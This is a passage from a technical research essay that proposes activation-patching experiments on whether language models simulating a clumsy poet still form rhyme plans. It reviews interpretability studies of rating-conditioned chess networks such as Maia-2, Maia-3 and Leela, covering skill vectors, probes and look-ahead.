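- Five pairs are too few to estimate a spread well. Ma and Rui calculated their interval by repeatedly resampling the five pairs, which tends to understate the spread by about a tenth, so the true figure could easily be 0.19 or more.
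- The spread of 0.17 comes from a model writing without a persona. A clumsy poet's results could vary more or less than that.
- The calculation treats the pairs as independent. If 45 pairs draw on only ten rhyme families, some of them will tend to succeed or fail together.

A pilot with about 15 pairs would give a better estimate of the spread. The researcher could use that estimate to set the number of pairs for the main test, which would use new couplets.

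Taking more samples from each prompt helps only up to a point. Miller divides the variation in scores into real differences between questions and random variation in the answers, and only the random part shrinks with repeated sampling. Ma and Rui took 20 samples per pair and had a success rate of 0.63, so random variation contributed roughly 0.63 × 0.37 / 20 ≈ 0.012 to a total variance of 0.17² ≈ 0.029. With 50 samples it would contribute about 0.005, reducing the standard deviation from 0.17 to about 0.15, and unlimited samples would reduce it only to about 0.13.

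In the version of the test that uses "a" and "an", the researcher can avoid this random variation altogether by reading the probability of each article directly from the model, as Miller recommends when an answer is a single token.

The researcher should also decide in advance what will count as the same plan. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, because a small experiment can miss a real one. Jacopin set his criteria before his patching runs and reported the smallest effect the runs could detect, a change in 1.4 percent of lines. For the poet test, a reasonable rule would be that a plan transfers well only if the whole interval for the ratio is above 0.80, and poorly only if the whole interval is below 0.50. Any other result would be inconclusive.

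### Controls

The controls show how much a patch changes the rhyme for reasons unrelated to the speaker's skill.

| Control | What the researcher does | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Self-patch | Copies a run's activity back into the same run | No change in the output |
| Paraphrased prompt | Patches between two wordings of the same persona | A ratio close to 1 |
| Style-only persona | Patches from a skilled, ornate poet to a skilled, plain one | About the same ratio as for paraphrases |
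| Irrelevant persona | Patches from a skilled, left-handed poet to a skilled, right-handed one | About the same ratio as for paraphrases |
| Same rhyme | Patches from the other speaker with the same first line | No change in the receiving speaker's rhyme rate |
| Random patch | Makes a random change of the same size as a real patch | No increase in the donor's rhyme |

The paraphrases give the most useful comparison for the transfer ratio. "These couplets are by a skilled poet" and "A skilled poet wrote these couplets" describe the same speaker, so any shortfall from 1 comes from wording and chance. A cross-persona ratio of 0.90 would be unremarkable if paraphrases gave 0.91, but it could reflect a small difference between the speakers if they gave 0.99. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) similarly compares two samples from the same model to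 see how large a difference appears when there is no real one.

Paraphrases of one prompt will often succeed or fail together, so treating them as independent results would make the confidence interval too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* resamples whole questions, with all their paraphrases, for this reason. In the poet test, the researcher should resample whole pairs of first lines, keeping every speaker, wording and patching direction for a pair together.

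The style-only control uses the plain and ornate personas from the manipulation check. If patching between styles reduces the effect as much as patching between skill levels, skill probably isn't responsible for the drop.

The researcher should try several details for the irrelevant persona, since one may not be enough. Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested twelve names and six favourite colours, and scored each model by the worst result in a group, because an average could hide one harmful detail. Handedness is a better choice for verse than a favourite colour, because "green" or "blue" is more likely to turn up as a rhyme.

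The random patch should change the activity by as much as the real patch does, but in a random direction. This control shows whether any disturbance of that size disrupts the rhyme.

Self-patches mainly catch programming errors. They changed essentially nothing in any of Jacopin's 42 runs. He also patched a position in the middle of a line, before the two poems differed, and this should have had no effect either. An earlier version of his code failed that check and turned out to have a bug. A researcher could also run the procedure on Gemma 2 2B. If patching the line break appeared to work well there, the code or the scoring would probably be wrong.

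### A name that comes after the line break

In the main test, the model reads about the speaker before the first line, so the persona can affect the plan from the start. A variant identifies the speaker only after the line break. Its prompt introduces Isabelle, a skilled poet, and Victor, a clumsy one, and gives examples of each finishing couplets that someone else began. It then gives a new first line, a line break, and the name of the poet who will write the second line.

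The model can't use later text when it processes an earlier token, so its activity at the line break is identical whether "Isabelle" or "Victor" comes next. Any difference between their second lines must arise after the line break. This separates the speaker's effect on forming a plan from the speaker's effect on using one.

Suppose the main test finds no usable rhyme plan at the clumsy poet's line break. In the late-name version, patching the line break gives Isabelle a new rhyme in 60 percent of lines, so a plan is available before the name appears. If Victor still rhymes as rarely as in the main test, the model can write badly even when a good plan is available, and it may leave out the plan only when the prompt identifies a clumsy poet in advance. If Victor rhymes much more often, introducing the persona early probably prevented the plan from forming.

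The name might also be a weaker cue than the original persona prompt. To check this, the researcher should run the same prompts with the name moved to just before the first line, and compare the results with those from the late-name prompts. Swapping the names, so that Victor is the skilled poet in half the runs, would cancel any effect of the names themselves.

Patching can show how Victor's lines go wrong. If Isabelle rhymes in 90 percent of unpatched lines and Victor in about 23 percent, he rhymes about a quarter as often. If a patch at the line break also changes his lines a quarter as often, say 15 percent compared with 60 percent of hers, the simplest explanation would be that both speakers use the same plan but Victor uses it less often.

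If the patch changes Isabelle's lines but none of Victor's, the model may have blocked his plan or made a new one after reading his name. The researcher can then copy the activity at the last token of Victor's name from a "fear" run into a "fright" run. A change in the ending of his line would show that this position holds information the model uses to write it. If patching the line break changes neither poet's lines, the model may plan only after reading the name, and this variant can't show how it would use a plan made in advance.

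### A skilled poet who parodies a bad one

The other variant tests for planned failure by giving the model the same sample couplets under two labels, such as "by a clumsy poet" and "by a skilled poet parodying a clumsy poet". The samples should mostly miss their rhymes, because a parody of bad verse could otherwise rely on forced rhymes. Comparing the two speakers' plans makes sense only if both fail to rhyme about equally often.

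The simplest check is to count accidental rhymes. To estimate how many chance would produce, the researcher can match each second line with a randomly chosen first line on a similar subject and count the rhymes. Suppose 3 percent rhyme by chance, or 15 in 500. Chance would then give a speaker seven or fewer rhymes in 500 real couplets only about 2 percent of the time. If the parodist has three and the clumsy poet has 16, the parodist is probably avoiding rhymes and the clumsy poet is probably ignoring them. If both have three, the model may be treating the clumsy poet as a kind of parody.

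This count works only for a clumsy poet who almost never rhymes. A poet who rhymes in 20 percent of lines does so far more often than chance, and those rhymes could hide deliberate failures in the other lines.

Patching is a more direct test. The researcher copies the activations at the line break from the parodist's "fear" run into the parodist's "fright" run and prevents the model from attending to the last word of the first line. If those activations encode a sound to avoid, the parodist should now avoid rhymes for "fear" and start producing accidental rhymes for "fright" at about the chance rate. If that rate is 3 percent, 45 pairs with 50 lines each would give about 68 rhyming lines, enough to detect a clear rise from almost none. The same result with the clumsy poet would support the planned-failure account over a missing plan or a shared planner that ignores rhyme.

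Researchers can also patch the parodist's activity into the skilled poet's run. A parodist may work out a good rhyme in order to avoid it, so the patch could help the skilled poet rhyme. If the transfer ratio were 0.85 from the parodist and 0.20 from the clumsy poet, the model would have different representations for a poet who chooses not to rhyme and one who can't. Two high ratios would be harder to interpret, because the model could be planning a rhyme that the clumsy poet fails to use or one that the clumsy poet is meant to avoid. Patching within the clumsy poet's own runs would help to distinguish these, because the sound the poet avoids should change only if the failure is planned.

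## What changes in chess models when the player's rating changes

Some chess networks take a board position and a player's rating as inputs and predict the move that a person with that rating would make. A researcher can therefore change the simulated player's skill without writing a persona prompt, by changing only the rating and keeping the position and the network's weights the same.

Elo ratings estimate players' strength from their results against each other, and normally run from about 500 for beginners to 3000 for top professionals. A player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about 75 percent of the time, according to *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024).

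Chess moves are also easier to judge than verse. A move that gives away the queen for nothing is almost always a mistake, whereas a missed rhyme might be deliberate. Engines such as Stockfish, which play far better than any person, can estimate how much each move changes a player's chance of winning. The training games also come with the players' ratings, so a network that takes ratings as inputs doesn't have to infer how good the player is. Many different people share a rating, so the network predicts what players at that level tend to do.

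### A model that infers the rating

This line of research began with *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024), which trained small language models on the written records of 16 million games from Lichess, an online chess site. The larger model had 16 layers and 50 million parameters. It read each game as a string of characters, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", without the players' ratings, and learned only to predict the next character.

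A linear probe on this model identified the contents of each square of the board with 99.6 percent accuracy. Another probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5 percent accuracy, using the model's activity between turns 25 and 35. On a network with random weights, the best such probe reached 69.3 percent, since even an untrained network passes on some information about the moves. The other 21 points of accuracy reflect what the model had learned.

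To test whether the model uses this information, Karvonen averaged its activity over 2,000 high-skill games and subtracted the average over 2,000 low-skill games. He added or subtracted this difference, the skill vector, while the model played 5,000 games against Stockfish at its weakest setting, which has a rating of about 1300. Some games were played normally from the start, while others began with 20 random moves before the model took over. The table shows the larger model's win rate in percent, with a draw counting as half a win.

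| Start of the game | No change | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |

Twenty random moves look like the work of terrible players, so a good predictor should predict more terrible moves. Karvonen's probe classified 99.4 percent of these scrambled games as low-skill. That figure is weak evidence by itself, because the probe was trained on ordinary games and might classify any strange position as low-skill. But adding the skill vector made the model win 2.6 times as often, so it could play these positions much better than it had been. Damage to the network could explain why the model lost when the vector was subtracted, but it is unlikely to explain the extra wins when the vector was added.

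In normal games, the vector added less than three points. Karvonen suggests that the model had little unused skill, because the players in its training games had an average rating of 1690, above the model's own level.

Probes for the player's skill were most accurate at the last layer, whereas probes for the board were most accurate at layer 12. Karvonen hypothesizes that the model computes the board and a range of possible moves while it separately estimates the player's skill, and that this estimate influences the choice of move late in the network, which would be a form of late adjustment. Adding the vector worked best at layers 11 to 15, which fits the hypothesis, but he tried only some combinations of layers.

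### What Maia-2 represents at each rating

Tang and colleagues built Maia-2 to predict human moves at every level, including the mistakes. Its predecessor, Maia, was a set of nine networks, each trained on players at a different level. Maia-2 is a single network, and its predictions change more smoothly with rating. The probability it gives the correct move rises steadily as the rating rises in 27 percent of positions, compared with only about 1 percent for Maia. This doesn't show that Maia-2 uses the same circuit for all players, though, because one network can contain several.

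Maia-2 sorts ratings into 11 groups and learns a vector for each. The first part of the network processes the board without any information about the players. Two transformer blocks follow. In each one, the ratings change the attention queries, which determine what information attention brings together:

query = query from the board + (player's rating vector, opponent's rating vector) × learned weights

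The player's rating can change how the network combines features of the board, but the network starts with the same features for every player.

Jiao and colleagues used Maia-2 to test two explanations of weak play. When the network plays as a beginner, it may represent less about the board, or it may represent just as much and use it differently. They collected about 1.15 million positions in which the network's first choice at the lowest rating is a blunder, a move that reduces the chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. In each position, the first choice becomes the best move at some higher rating and stays so at every rating above that. Selecting these positions works like a manipulation check, because it ensures that the rating changes the quality of play in all of them.

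They then listed 172 concepts that a program can check from the board alone. One is whether the player's piece on a particular square has more attackers than defenders, and another is whether a knight attacks two more valuable pieces at once. In 93.6 percent of the positions, the network dealt with at least one of these concepts correctly at high ratings but not at low ones.

The researchers trained a separate probe for each concept at each rating. Average accuracy was about 96 percent, where guessing would give 50, and the standard deviation across ratings for a typical concept was only 0.57 points. Probes also worked at ratings they had not been trained on. Those trained at the highest rating were still about 93 percent accurate at the lowest. The network therefore still stores these facts about the board when it plays as a beginner, in nearly the same form.

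Some of this stability probably comes from the network's design. Features that the network computes before it uses the rating stay in the residual stream, so a probe might detect them there even if later blocks don't use them. The sound of "fright" causes a similar problem in the poet test.

Tang and colleagues' own probes could read simple facts, such as whether the player has two bishops or can capture the opponent's queen, equally well at every rating. But they could read Stockfish's overall evaluation of the position more easily when the network played as a stronger player. So the network keeps the simple facts at low ratings, while its representation of who is winning seems to get worse. A plan probably depends on both.

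### Recovering good moves from a beginner's activity

If the network still contains the information, using it differently should produce better moves. Jiao and colleagues tested this by retraining only the final layer, which turns the network's activity into a score for each move and contains 8.2 percent of its parameters. They trained a separate version of this layer for each of 71 concepts with enough suitable positions, teaching it to choose the best move whatever the player's rating.

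The researchers also tried steering, which does not change the weights. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activity in the second transformer block into features, then amplified the ones most closely associated with the relevant concept. As a control, they amplified random features. The table shows how often the network chose the best move, in percent.

| Rating | Original network | Random features amplified | Relevant features amplified | New output layer |
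|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4 | 16.3 | 42.7 | 82.8 |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3 | 45.6 | 57.3 | 85.4 |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1 | 62.9 | 69.8 | 87.0 |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9 | 78.1 | 81.9 | 88.3 |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4 | 89.4 | 90.7 | 91.2 |

The starting figure is low partly because the network blunders in all the chosen positions at the lowest rating. Even so, the new output layers cut the share of blunders from 52.5 to 8.0 percent at ratings where the original network chose the wrong move.

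A new layer might have learned special rules for beginners' activity, so the researchers repeated the experiment, training the new layers only on activity from the highest rating. At ratings below 1200, these layers chose the best move 80.0 percent of the time. This resembles cross-persona patching in that something that works for a strong player also works on a weak player's activity.

It is less clear how much of the skill the new layers supplied themselves. The researchers trained each layer only on positions where the best move dealt with a particular concept, such as a threat to a piece on one square, so they had in effect already picked out what mattered in the position. A human beginner would also play better after a hint that the knight on e4 was under attack. On positions involving other concepts, the layers mostly did worse than the original network. Jiao and colleagues take this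 as evidence that the layers recovered specific knowledge rather than simply becoming stronger players. That seems right, but it also means that no single new layer made the beginner network strong.

Steering has a similar limitation, because the researchers chose the features to match the concept and tuned the strength for each rating. But it left the original output layer in place, so the network still chose the better moves in its usual way. Steering relevant features gained 28 points at the lowest ratings, while steering random ones gained two. Probe accuracy rose by less than one point, so the facts were about as readable as before.

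These experiments make it unlikely that Maia-2 blunders because it represents the board incorrectly. They don't show where in the network the rating normally changes the choice of move, or that the network has a plan. All 172 concepts describe the current position, and a player can notice that a knight is in danger without thinking about the next three moves. Separate tests of look-ahead are needed to determine whether such networks represent weaker players' later moves.

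### Deeper layers in Maia-3

Maia-3 handles ratings differently. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, trained three versions of it, the largest of which correctly predicted 57.1 percent of human moves. Instead of sorting ratings into groups, the network blends two learned vectors, one for an extremely weak player and one for an extremely strong one. For a rating r:

rating vector = (1 − r/5000) × weak vector + (r/5000) × strong vector

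Raising the player's rating from 700 to 2500 increases the strong vector's share of the mix from 14 to 50 percent. The network attaches the mixed vector to each of the 64 squares before the first layer, so every layer can respond to the rating, unlike in Maia-2, where the layers that first process the board cannot.

Litman removed heads from the middle-sized version, which has eight layers of 16 attention heads, and measured how much the score for a particular move changed. He did this at 19 ratings from 700 to 2500, then calculated the average depth of the effects:

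average depth = sum of (layer × size of effect) / sum of (size of effect)

For knight forks of the king and queen, the average moved 0.88 layers deeper as the rating rose from 700 to 2500. For forks by pawns, bishops and rooks, it moved 0.52 to 0.55 layers deeper. For all four pieces, the average increased at each of the 18 steps. It changed fastest at low ratings, and more than half of the knight's shift came between 700 and 1100.

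These figures come from positions in which the fork was the network's first choice at every rating, but the parts of the network that contributed to that choice changed with the rating. A researcher could use the same design in the poet test by choosing couplets that both poets end with "night" and comparing which attention heads matter for that word. Any difference in the heads would then be harder to attribute to the poets' choice of words.

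A deeper average doesn't mean that the early layers stopped contributing. Suppose a head in layer 2 has an effect of 0.6 at both ratings, while the effect of a head in layer 5 rises from 0.1 to 0.6 (invented numbers). The average depth rises by about one layer, although the early head hasn't changed:

(2 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.1) / 0.7 ≈ 2.4

(2 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.6) / 1.2 = 3.5

Litman's knight forks roughly follow this pattern. The steady head is in layer 2 (counting from 0), and the two growing heads are in layers 5 and 7. At a rating of 2500, the growing heads account for 30 percent of the total effect of all 128 heads. The layer 2 head seems to connect valuable pieces that are near each other on diagonals. The layer 5 head follows the knight's L-shaped move, and its attention is strongest between a valuable piece and a square from which a knight could fork it. These descriptions come from looking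 at attention patterns, so they are only a first guess at what the heads compute.

Much of the shift also occurs for moves that are not forks. In the same positions, the network's best alternative move depended on deeper layers as the rating rose, by 0.22 to 0.29 layers, and its most likely blunder did too, by 0.21 to 0.32. This general shift accounts for about two-fifths to a half of the change in forks for pawns, bishops and rooks. The blunders' average depth increased even though they became less likely at higher ratings, which helps to rule out the explanation that moves depend on deeper layers because the network becomes more confident in them.

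Removing a head could also have misleading side effects, so Litman used another measure that leaves the network intact. He read each fork's score at every layer and noted the layer where it passed 75 percent of its final value. That layer also came later at higher ratings.

Litman's results on chess puzzles don't support the idea that Maia-3 plans further ahead when it plays as a stronger player, though he points out that human experts do plan further ahead than novices. If deeper layers meant a longer plan, a checkmate that takes three moves should shift more than a checkmate that takes one. Compared with other moves in the same positions, the shifts were 0.12 and 0.15 layers, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The type of move predicted the shift better than the length of the solution did. Maia-3 may be using the deeper layers to calculate the next move more precisely.

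### Whether the results conflict

Jiao and colleagues found that Maia-2's representation of the board hardly changes with the rating, while Litman found that Maia-3's computation changes steadily. These results are compatible because a probe measures whether a fact can be read from the model's activations, while removing a head measures whether that head affects a move. Maia-3 could represent the positions of the king and queen equally well at every rating, but use deeper heads to find a fork from them mainly when it simulates a strong player.

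These findings seem to partly conflict. If the deeper heads are essential at high ratings, the network's activity when it simulates a beginner should lack the result of their work, and a new output layer shouldn't recover the best move so often. Perhaps training on a single concept made up for the missing work, or perhaps the deeper heads strengthen a result the network has already computed. The choice of positions may also matter, because Litman's main figures come from forks that the network finds at every rating, while Jiao and colleagues used only positions in which the simulated beginner fails. The network may not need the deeper heads to find those forks at a beginner's rating.

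Differences between the networks also make a direct comparison difficult. Maia-2 has only two transformer blocks after its first stage, which leaves little room for a shift in depth.

It would help to repeat both experiments on Maia-3. A researcher could take knight forks that the network misses at a rating of 700 but finds at 2500, train a new output layer on the network's activity at 2500, and apply it to the activity at 700. If the layer finds most of the forks, the activity at 700 already contains the information needed to find them. If it doesn't, the researcher could copy the outputs of the layer 5 and layer 7 heads from the 2500 run into the 700 run. If the network then found the forks, that would mean these heads supply something it lacks at 700.

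For the poet test, the chess results mainly show that a model can produce poor output despite having good internal information, and that the same output can depend on different parts of the model for different speakers. They give no direct evidence that a model simulating a clumsy poet internally represents a rhyme it doesn't write.

### Ratings written into a game record

Maia-2 and Maia-3 receive the rating as a learned vector and score every possible move at once, whereas a language model would have to read the rating as text and write the move token by token. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) introduces Allie, a network that is closer to a language model because it reads a game as a sequence of moves, much as a language model reads words. Vectors for both players' ratings come before the first move, where a persona prompt would be. Allie could therefore be useful for testing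 cross-persona patching before trying it on verse, although its ratings are still not text.

General language models can read players' ratings in the header of a game record, the lines above the moves that list the players and other details. Changing those ratings would be an unusually clean persona swap, because only a few digits change. In 2023, Carlini used such a header to get OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct to play chess. The header listed the players as Garry Kasparov, rated 2900, and Magnus Carlsen, rated 2800. As Carlini points out, the model was predicting a likely game record rather than trying to win, and most records online contain good moves.

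A model given a high rating in the header might play no worse with a low one. *ChessGPT* (2023) tested a language model trained on chess games and text about chess, and found that changing the ratings made only minor differences to its move scores. The paper suggests that the model may have learned an average way of playing for all players. In that case, the rating would fail the manipulation check.

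In *UniMaia*, Siu and Istead (2026) prompted GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct with headers containing the real players' ratings and measured how often it predicted their moves. On a set of fast games, it predicted 55.0 percent of moves correctly, compared with 56.4 percent for Allie and 52.3 percent for Maia-2. That is impressive for a general model, but most of this accuracy could come from predicting popular moves.

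A rough comparison with an earlier result suggests that the real ratings added only about half a percentage point to GPT-3.5's score. Monroe and colleagues cite the earlier score as 53.7 percent on the same collection of games, apparently with the fixed Kasparov and Carlsen header. Allie also scored 0.7 points higher in Siu and Istead's version of the test, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, and the half-point estimate allows for that difference. OpenAI hasn't released GPT-3.5's weights, so outside researchers can't look for the effect inside the model.

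Siu and Istead's UniMaia responds much more clearly to a rating stated in ordinary text. It combines a language model that reads the prompt with a strong chess network whose weights stay fixed. The language model's activity adjusts the chess network's computation at every layer. As the stated rating rises, the probabilities of different moves change fairly smoothly. But at ratings far below those in the training data, which contained no players under 600, UniMaia partly goes back to playing better moves. Siu and Istead think the fixed chess network probably causes this. Similarly, a language model simulating an extremely clumsy poet could write too well if the prompt describes someone unlike any writer in its training data.

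A similar test on an open language model would need game records that players at either level could plausibly have produced. Otherwise, the moves may contradict the header. Suppose the header makes a strong player 20 times as likely as a weak one, but each move so far is twice as likely to come from the weak player (invented numbers). After five such moves, the odds in favour of the strong player are:

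20 / 2⁵ ≈ 0.63

The weak player is now more likely, even though the header still gives a high rating. Karvonen's scrambled games suggest that a model can make this kind of inference from the moves alone.

The researcher could make two versions of each game record, one with both players rated 1000 in the header and one with both rated 2500, and have the model write the next move many times for each. A chess engine would measure how much the moves reduce the player's chance of winning on average, and the researcher would count illegal moves separately. If the moves written under the 1000 rating aren't clearly worse, the header hasn't changed the simulated player's skill. If they are clearly worse, the researcher can apply Jiao and colleagues' probes at the last token before the move, and patch the model's activity at that token from one version into the other.

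## Testing look-ahead in careful, careless and weak players

The rating experiments on Maia-2 and Maia-3 did not settle whether a network plans less when it simulates a weak player. Answering this requires measuring the network's plan for later moves. Researchers have a method for doing so in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine that takes no rating as an input and always plays as well as it can.

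### How researchers found look-ahead in Leela

Leela normally combines a neural network with a program that searches through possible continuations. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search program. The network has 15 layers and scores every move in a single pass. Each of its 64 tokens represents one square of the board, so a researcher can change what the network has stored about a single square.

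In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The rook move is the third, counting both players' turns. If the network looks ahead, its activity at h4 should help it choose the knight move. To test this, the researchers made a "corrupted" board with a small change, such as an extra pawn, that makes the knight move a bad one. They then copied the network's activity at a single square from its run on the corrupted board into its run on the original.

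In the early layers, the patch had the largest effect at the square they had changed. In the late layers it had the largest effect at the square where the first move lands, because the network computes that move's score partly from there. In between, the third move's square became important. Patching it at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average. The log odds of a move with probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), so a move that starts at 50 percent falls to:

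1 / (1 + e^1.88) ≈ 0.13

The researchers also recorded the largest effect among the squares outside this pattern in each puzzle. It averaged only 0.55.

The puzzles were chosen to make simple explanations unlikely. Leela solves all 22,500 of them, but a tiny network with 390,000 parameters doesn't. The corrupted boards change Leela's choice but barely affect the tiny network, so the difference between the original and corrupted boards is probably too subtle for a simple rule of thumb to detect. This selection also makes the puzzles unusual. In 83 percent of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, often because the player has sacrificed a piece. The effects were weaker in the other 17 percent.

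Attention heads provide further evidence. One head in layer 12 often moves information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Setting that attention weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of puzzles. Other heads follow the way a particular piece moves. In puzzles that continue beyond the third move, stopping the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the third move's square lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of cases. This suggests that the network also works out what the piece could do from there. A probe predicted where the third move would land with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for a network with random weights.

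Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the method to longer lines. In most types of five-move puzzle, the fifth move's square affected the network's choice of move. A probe could also detect the seventh move's square, though not very accurately. In 609 puzzles with an alternative line of play, corrupting the squares involved in one line often made the network choose the other, so it seems to consider more than one continuation.

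The results depended heavily on the type of puzzle. Cruz labels puzzles by where the pieces land. In a "112" puzzle, the first two moves land on the same square and the third lands on a different one, while in a "123" puzzle all three squares differ. The layer 12 head matters most in 112 puzzles, and no single head has a strong effect in 123 puzzles.

### When the network finds a move and doesn't play it

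Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied Leela's output layer to its activity after each earlier layer to see which move it would choose if it stopped there. In some puzzles, which they call forgotten puzzles, the right move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not at the end. Using selection rules like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. About 87 percent of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead.

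Look-ahead still seemed to work in these positions. Patching the third move's square again had an unusually large effect, and probes predicted the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent for solved puzzles. In one forgotten puzzle, removing the same attention weight in layer 12 reduced the right move's probability from 5.8 to 1.0 percent, so even the initial 5.8 percent depended on look-ahead.

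The late layers increasingly favoured safe moves. When the researchers steered the network against this preference, it solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. This is good evidence that the preference can override a plan, but the steering also made the network more aggressive in general. The steered network solved 34 percent of a separate set of puzzles that the original network had not solved at any layer. Some of the recovered solutions may therefore come from this general increase in aggression.

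Forgotten puzzles are the closest known example of late adjustment in a network that looks ahead. A network simulating a beginner could similarly find a winning combination and then give it a low probability. But Leela isn't simulating a beginner in these puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues calculated that its training method would have put 93 percent of the weight on the right move in these positions, so Leela's failure to favor that move is a prediction error.

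### How far people look ahead

Human players look further ahead as they improve, at least in a simpler game. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) studied a game in which two players try to get four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 board. They fitted a computer model to each person's moves. The model evaluates positions by the patterns of pieces on the board, searches through continuations, and randomly leaves out some patterns on each move. From the fit, they estimated how many moves ahead each person plans and how often their attention lapses.

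Thirty people played over five sessions and gained 90 Elo points on average. The researchers attribute 36 points of the gain to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses. They found no sign that the players had become better at judging which patterns were valuable. Among 1,000 users of a mobile version, more experienced players also planned more deeply and had fewer lapses. The estimated depth of about four to six moves depends on the model's assumptions about when people stop searching, but depth increased with experience under a range of such assumptions.

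A player can therefore be weak without being careless. A weak player doesn't look as far ahead, while a careless one may look as far as a strong player but overlook something along the way. Both would lose games and have lower ratings. Since practice improved depth and attention together, lowering the rating in a chess network probably changes both.

### What weak and careless play would look like in a network

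A person's attention can lapse on one occasion and not on another. A network's activity is the same every time it processes the same board and rating, so it can represent carelessness only by spreading its probabilities. Let q be the chance that the player finds the right move when paying attention, h the chance after a lapse, and λ the chance of a lapse. Then:

P(right move) = (1 − λ) × q + λ × h

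Suppose a careful player finds the move 90 percent of the time, a player who misses the point of the position chooses it 5 percent of the time, and a careless player lapses 30 percent of the time (all invented numbers). The careless player's probability is:

0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.645

The network still has to find the right move to predict this player well. If a weak player can't see far enough to find that move, the probability that they play it is 0.05, and the network can predict that without looking ahead.

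Suppose that patching the third move's square removes everything that look-ahead contributed, leaving every player's probability at 0.05. The log odds would fall by 5.14 for the careful player, 3.54 for the careless one and zero for the weak one. The effect is smaller for the careless player than for the careful one, even though the network computed the same plan for both.

The length of the line should also matter. A weak player can find a checkmate in one move but not one that takes three, whereas a careless player sometimes misses both. A careless player's success should fall gradually as lines get longer, because there are more chances to slip. For example, if there are three things to notice and the player independently misses each 10 percent of the time, the chance of noticing all three is 0.9³ ≈ 0.73. A weak player's success should drop sharply once the line is too long.

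Careless and weak players should also make different mistakes. A weak player will tend to choose the move that looks best before the opponent replies. A careless player's mistake depends on what they overlooked, so their wrong moves should be more varied.

| Simulated player | Effect of patching the third move's square | Probability of the right move | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and strong | Large | High for short and long lines | Few |
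| Careless | Clear, but smaller in log odds | Somewhat lower for all lines, declining gradually with length | Spread over several moves, including in easy positions |
| Weak | Near zero when the line is too long for the player | Nearly normal for short lines, low for long ones | Concentrated on moves that look good at first |

The weak player's row applies only if the network itself looks less far ahead. If the network instead finds the move and then overrides it, the patch should still have an effect, as it does in Leela's forgotten puzzles.

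The test is harder when the network predicts a whole group of players. If 30 percent of the players at a given rating can't see the combination and the rest always pay attention, the network should again give the right move a probability of 0.645, so one position can't distinguish this group from a group of careless players. A mixture of players who look different distances ahead could even make that probability decline gradually as combinations get longer. The pattern of wrong moves would then be more informative, especially in easy positions.

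### Repeating the test in Maia-3

The missing experiment is to repeat the third-move patching in a network that takes ratings as inputs, varying only the rating. Maia-3 is well suited to this because its tokens are squares and, like Leela, it scores a move from the squares where the piece starts and lands. Maia-2's tokens don't correspond to individual squares, and Allie's are moves, so neither has a single token for the third move's square.

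As in the poet test, the researcher should first check that there is a plan to measure, here by patching the third move's square at a rating of 2500. Maia-3 may rely less on look-ahead than Leela does, because it learned from people's fast games rather than from a search program's results.

Maia-3 takes the previous seven positions as input along with the current one, so if a researcher adds a pawn only to the current board, that board won't match the earlier ones. Jenner and colleagues had a similar problem with Leela and retrained it slightly so that its output no longer depended on earlier positions. The same could work for Maia-3. A researcher could also train a version that takes only the current board as input, as Monroe and colleagues did to measure how much the earlier positions help.

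#### Choosing the positions

The positions can come from Lichess puzzles in which Maia-3 gives the right move a probability of at least 50 percent at a rating of 2500. As in the Leela experiment, they should be puzzles that a separate small network fails to solve, with corrupted boards that barely change that network's output. Maia-3 at a low rating shouldn't replace the small network, because choosing boards that barely change its output would guarantee a small effect at that rating.

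The researcher needs two groups of positions. In the first, the right move is the network's first choice at every rating, a selection rule that Litman used for forks. These positions show whether the same choice depends less on look-ahead at low ratings. In the second, the network chooses the right move at 2500 but not at 700, where a plan could be present but overridden. Each group should include both 112 and 123 puzzles, analysed separately. A set of one-move tactics would show whether the simulated player also fails when no look-ahead is needed.

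About 1,000 positions per group should be enough to detect an effect as large as Leela's. Jenner and colleagues report a margin of 0.04, or two standard errors, for about 22,500 puzzles. This implies a standard deviation of 0.02 × √22,500 = 3 between puzzles. With 1,000 positions, the 95 percent margin would be:

1.96 × 3 / √1,000 ≈ 0.19

#### Controlling for confidence

Maia-3 usually gives the right move a higher probability as the rating rises, and this alone can make a patch look more effective. Suppose only two moves are plausible, and a patch lowers the right one's probability from 90 to 50 percent. The log odds fall by 2.20. If the researcher halves all the network's final scores, which doesn't change its look-ahead, the same patch lowers the probability from 75 to 50 percent, and the log odds fall by only 1.10.

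When the right move is the first choice at both ratings, the researcher can scale down the scores at 2500 until the move has the same probability as at 700, then calculate the patch's effect again. If the effect is about the same as at 700, the original difference could have come from confidence. The researcher should also patch squares outside the line at each rating, in case the network has become more sensitive to any disturbance.

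#### Scaling the effects

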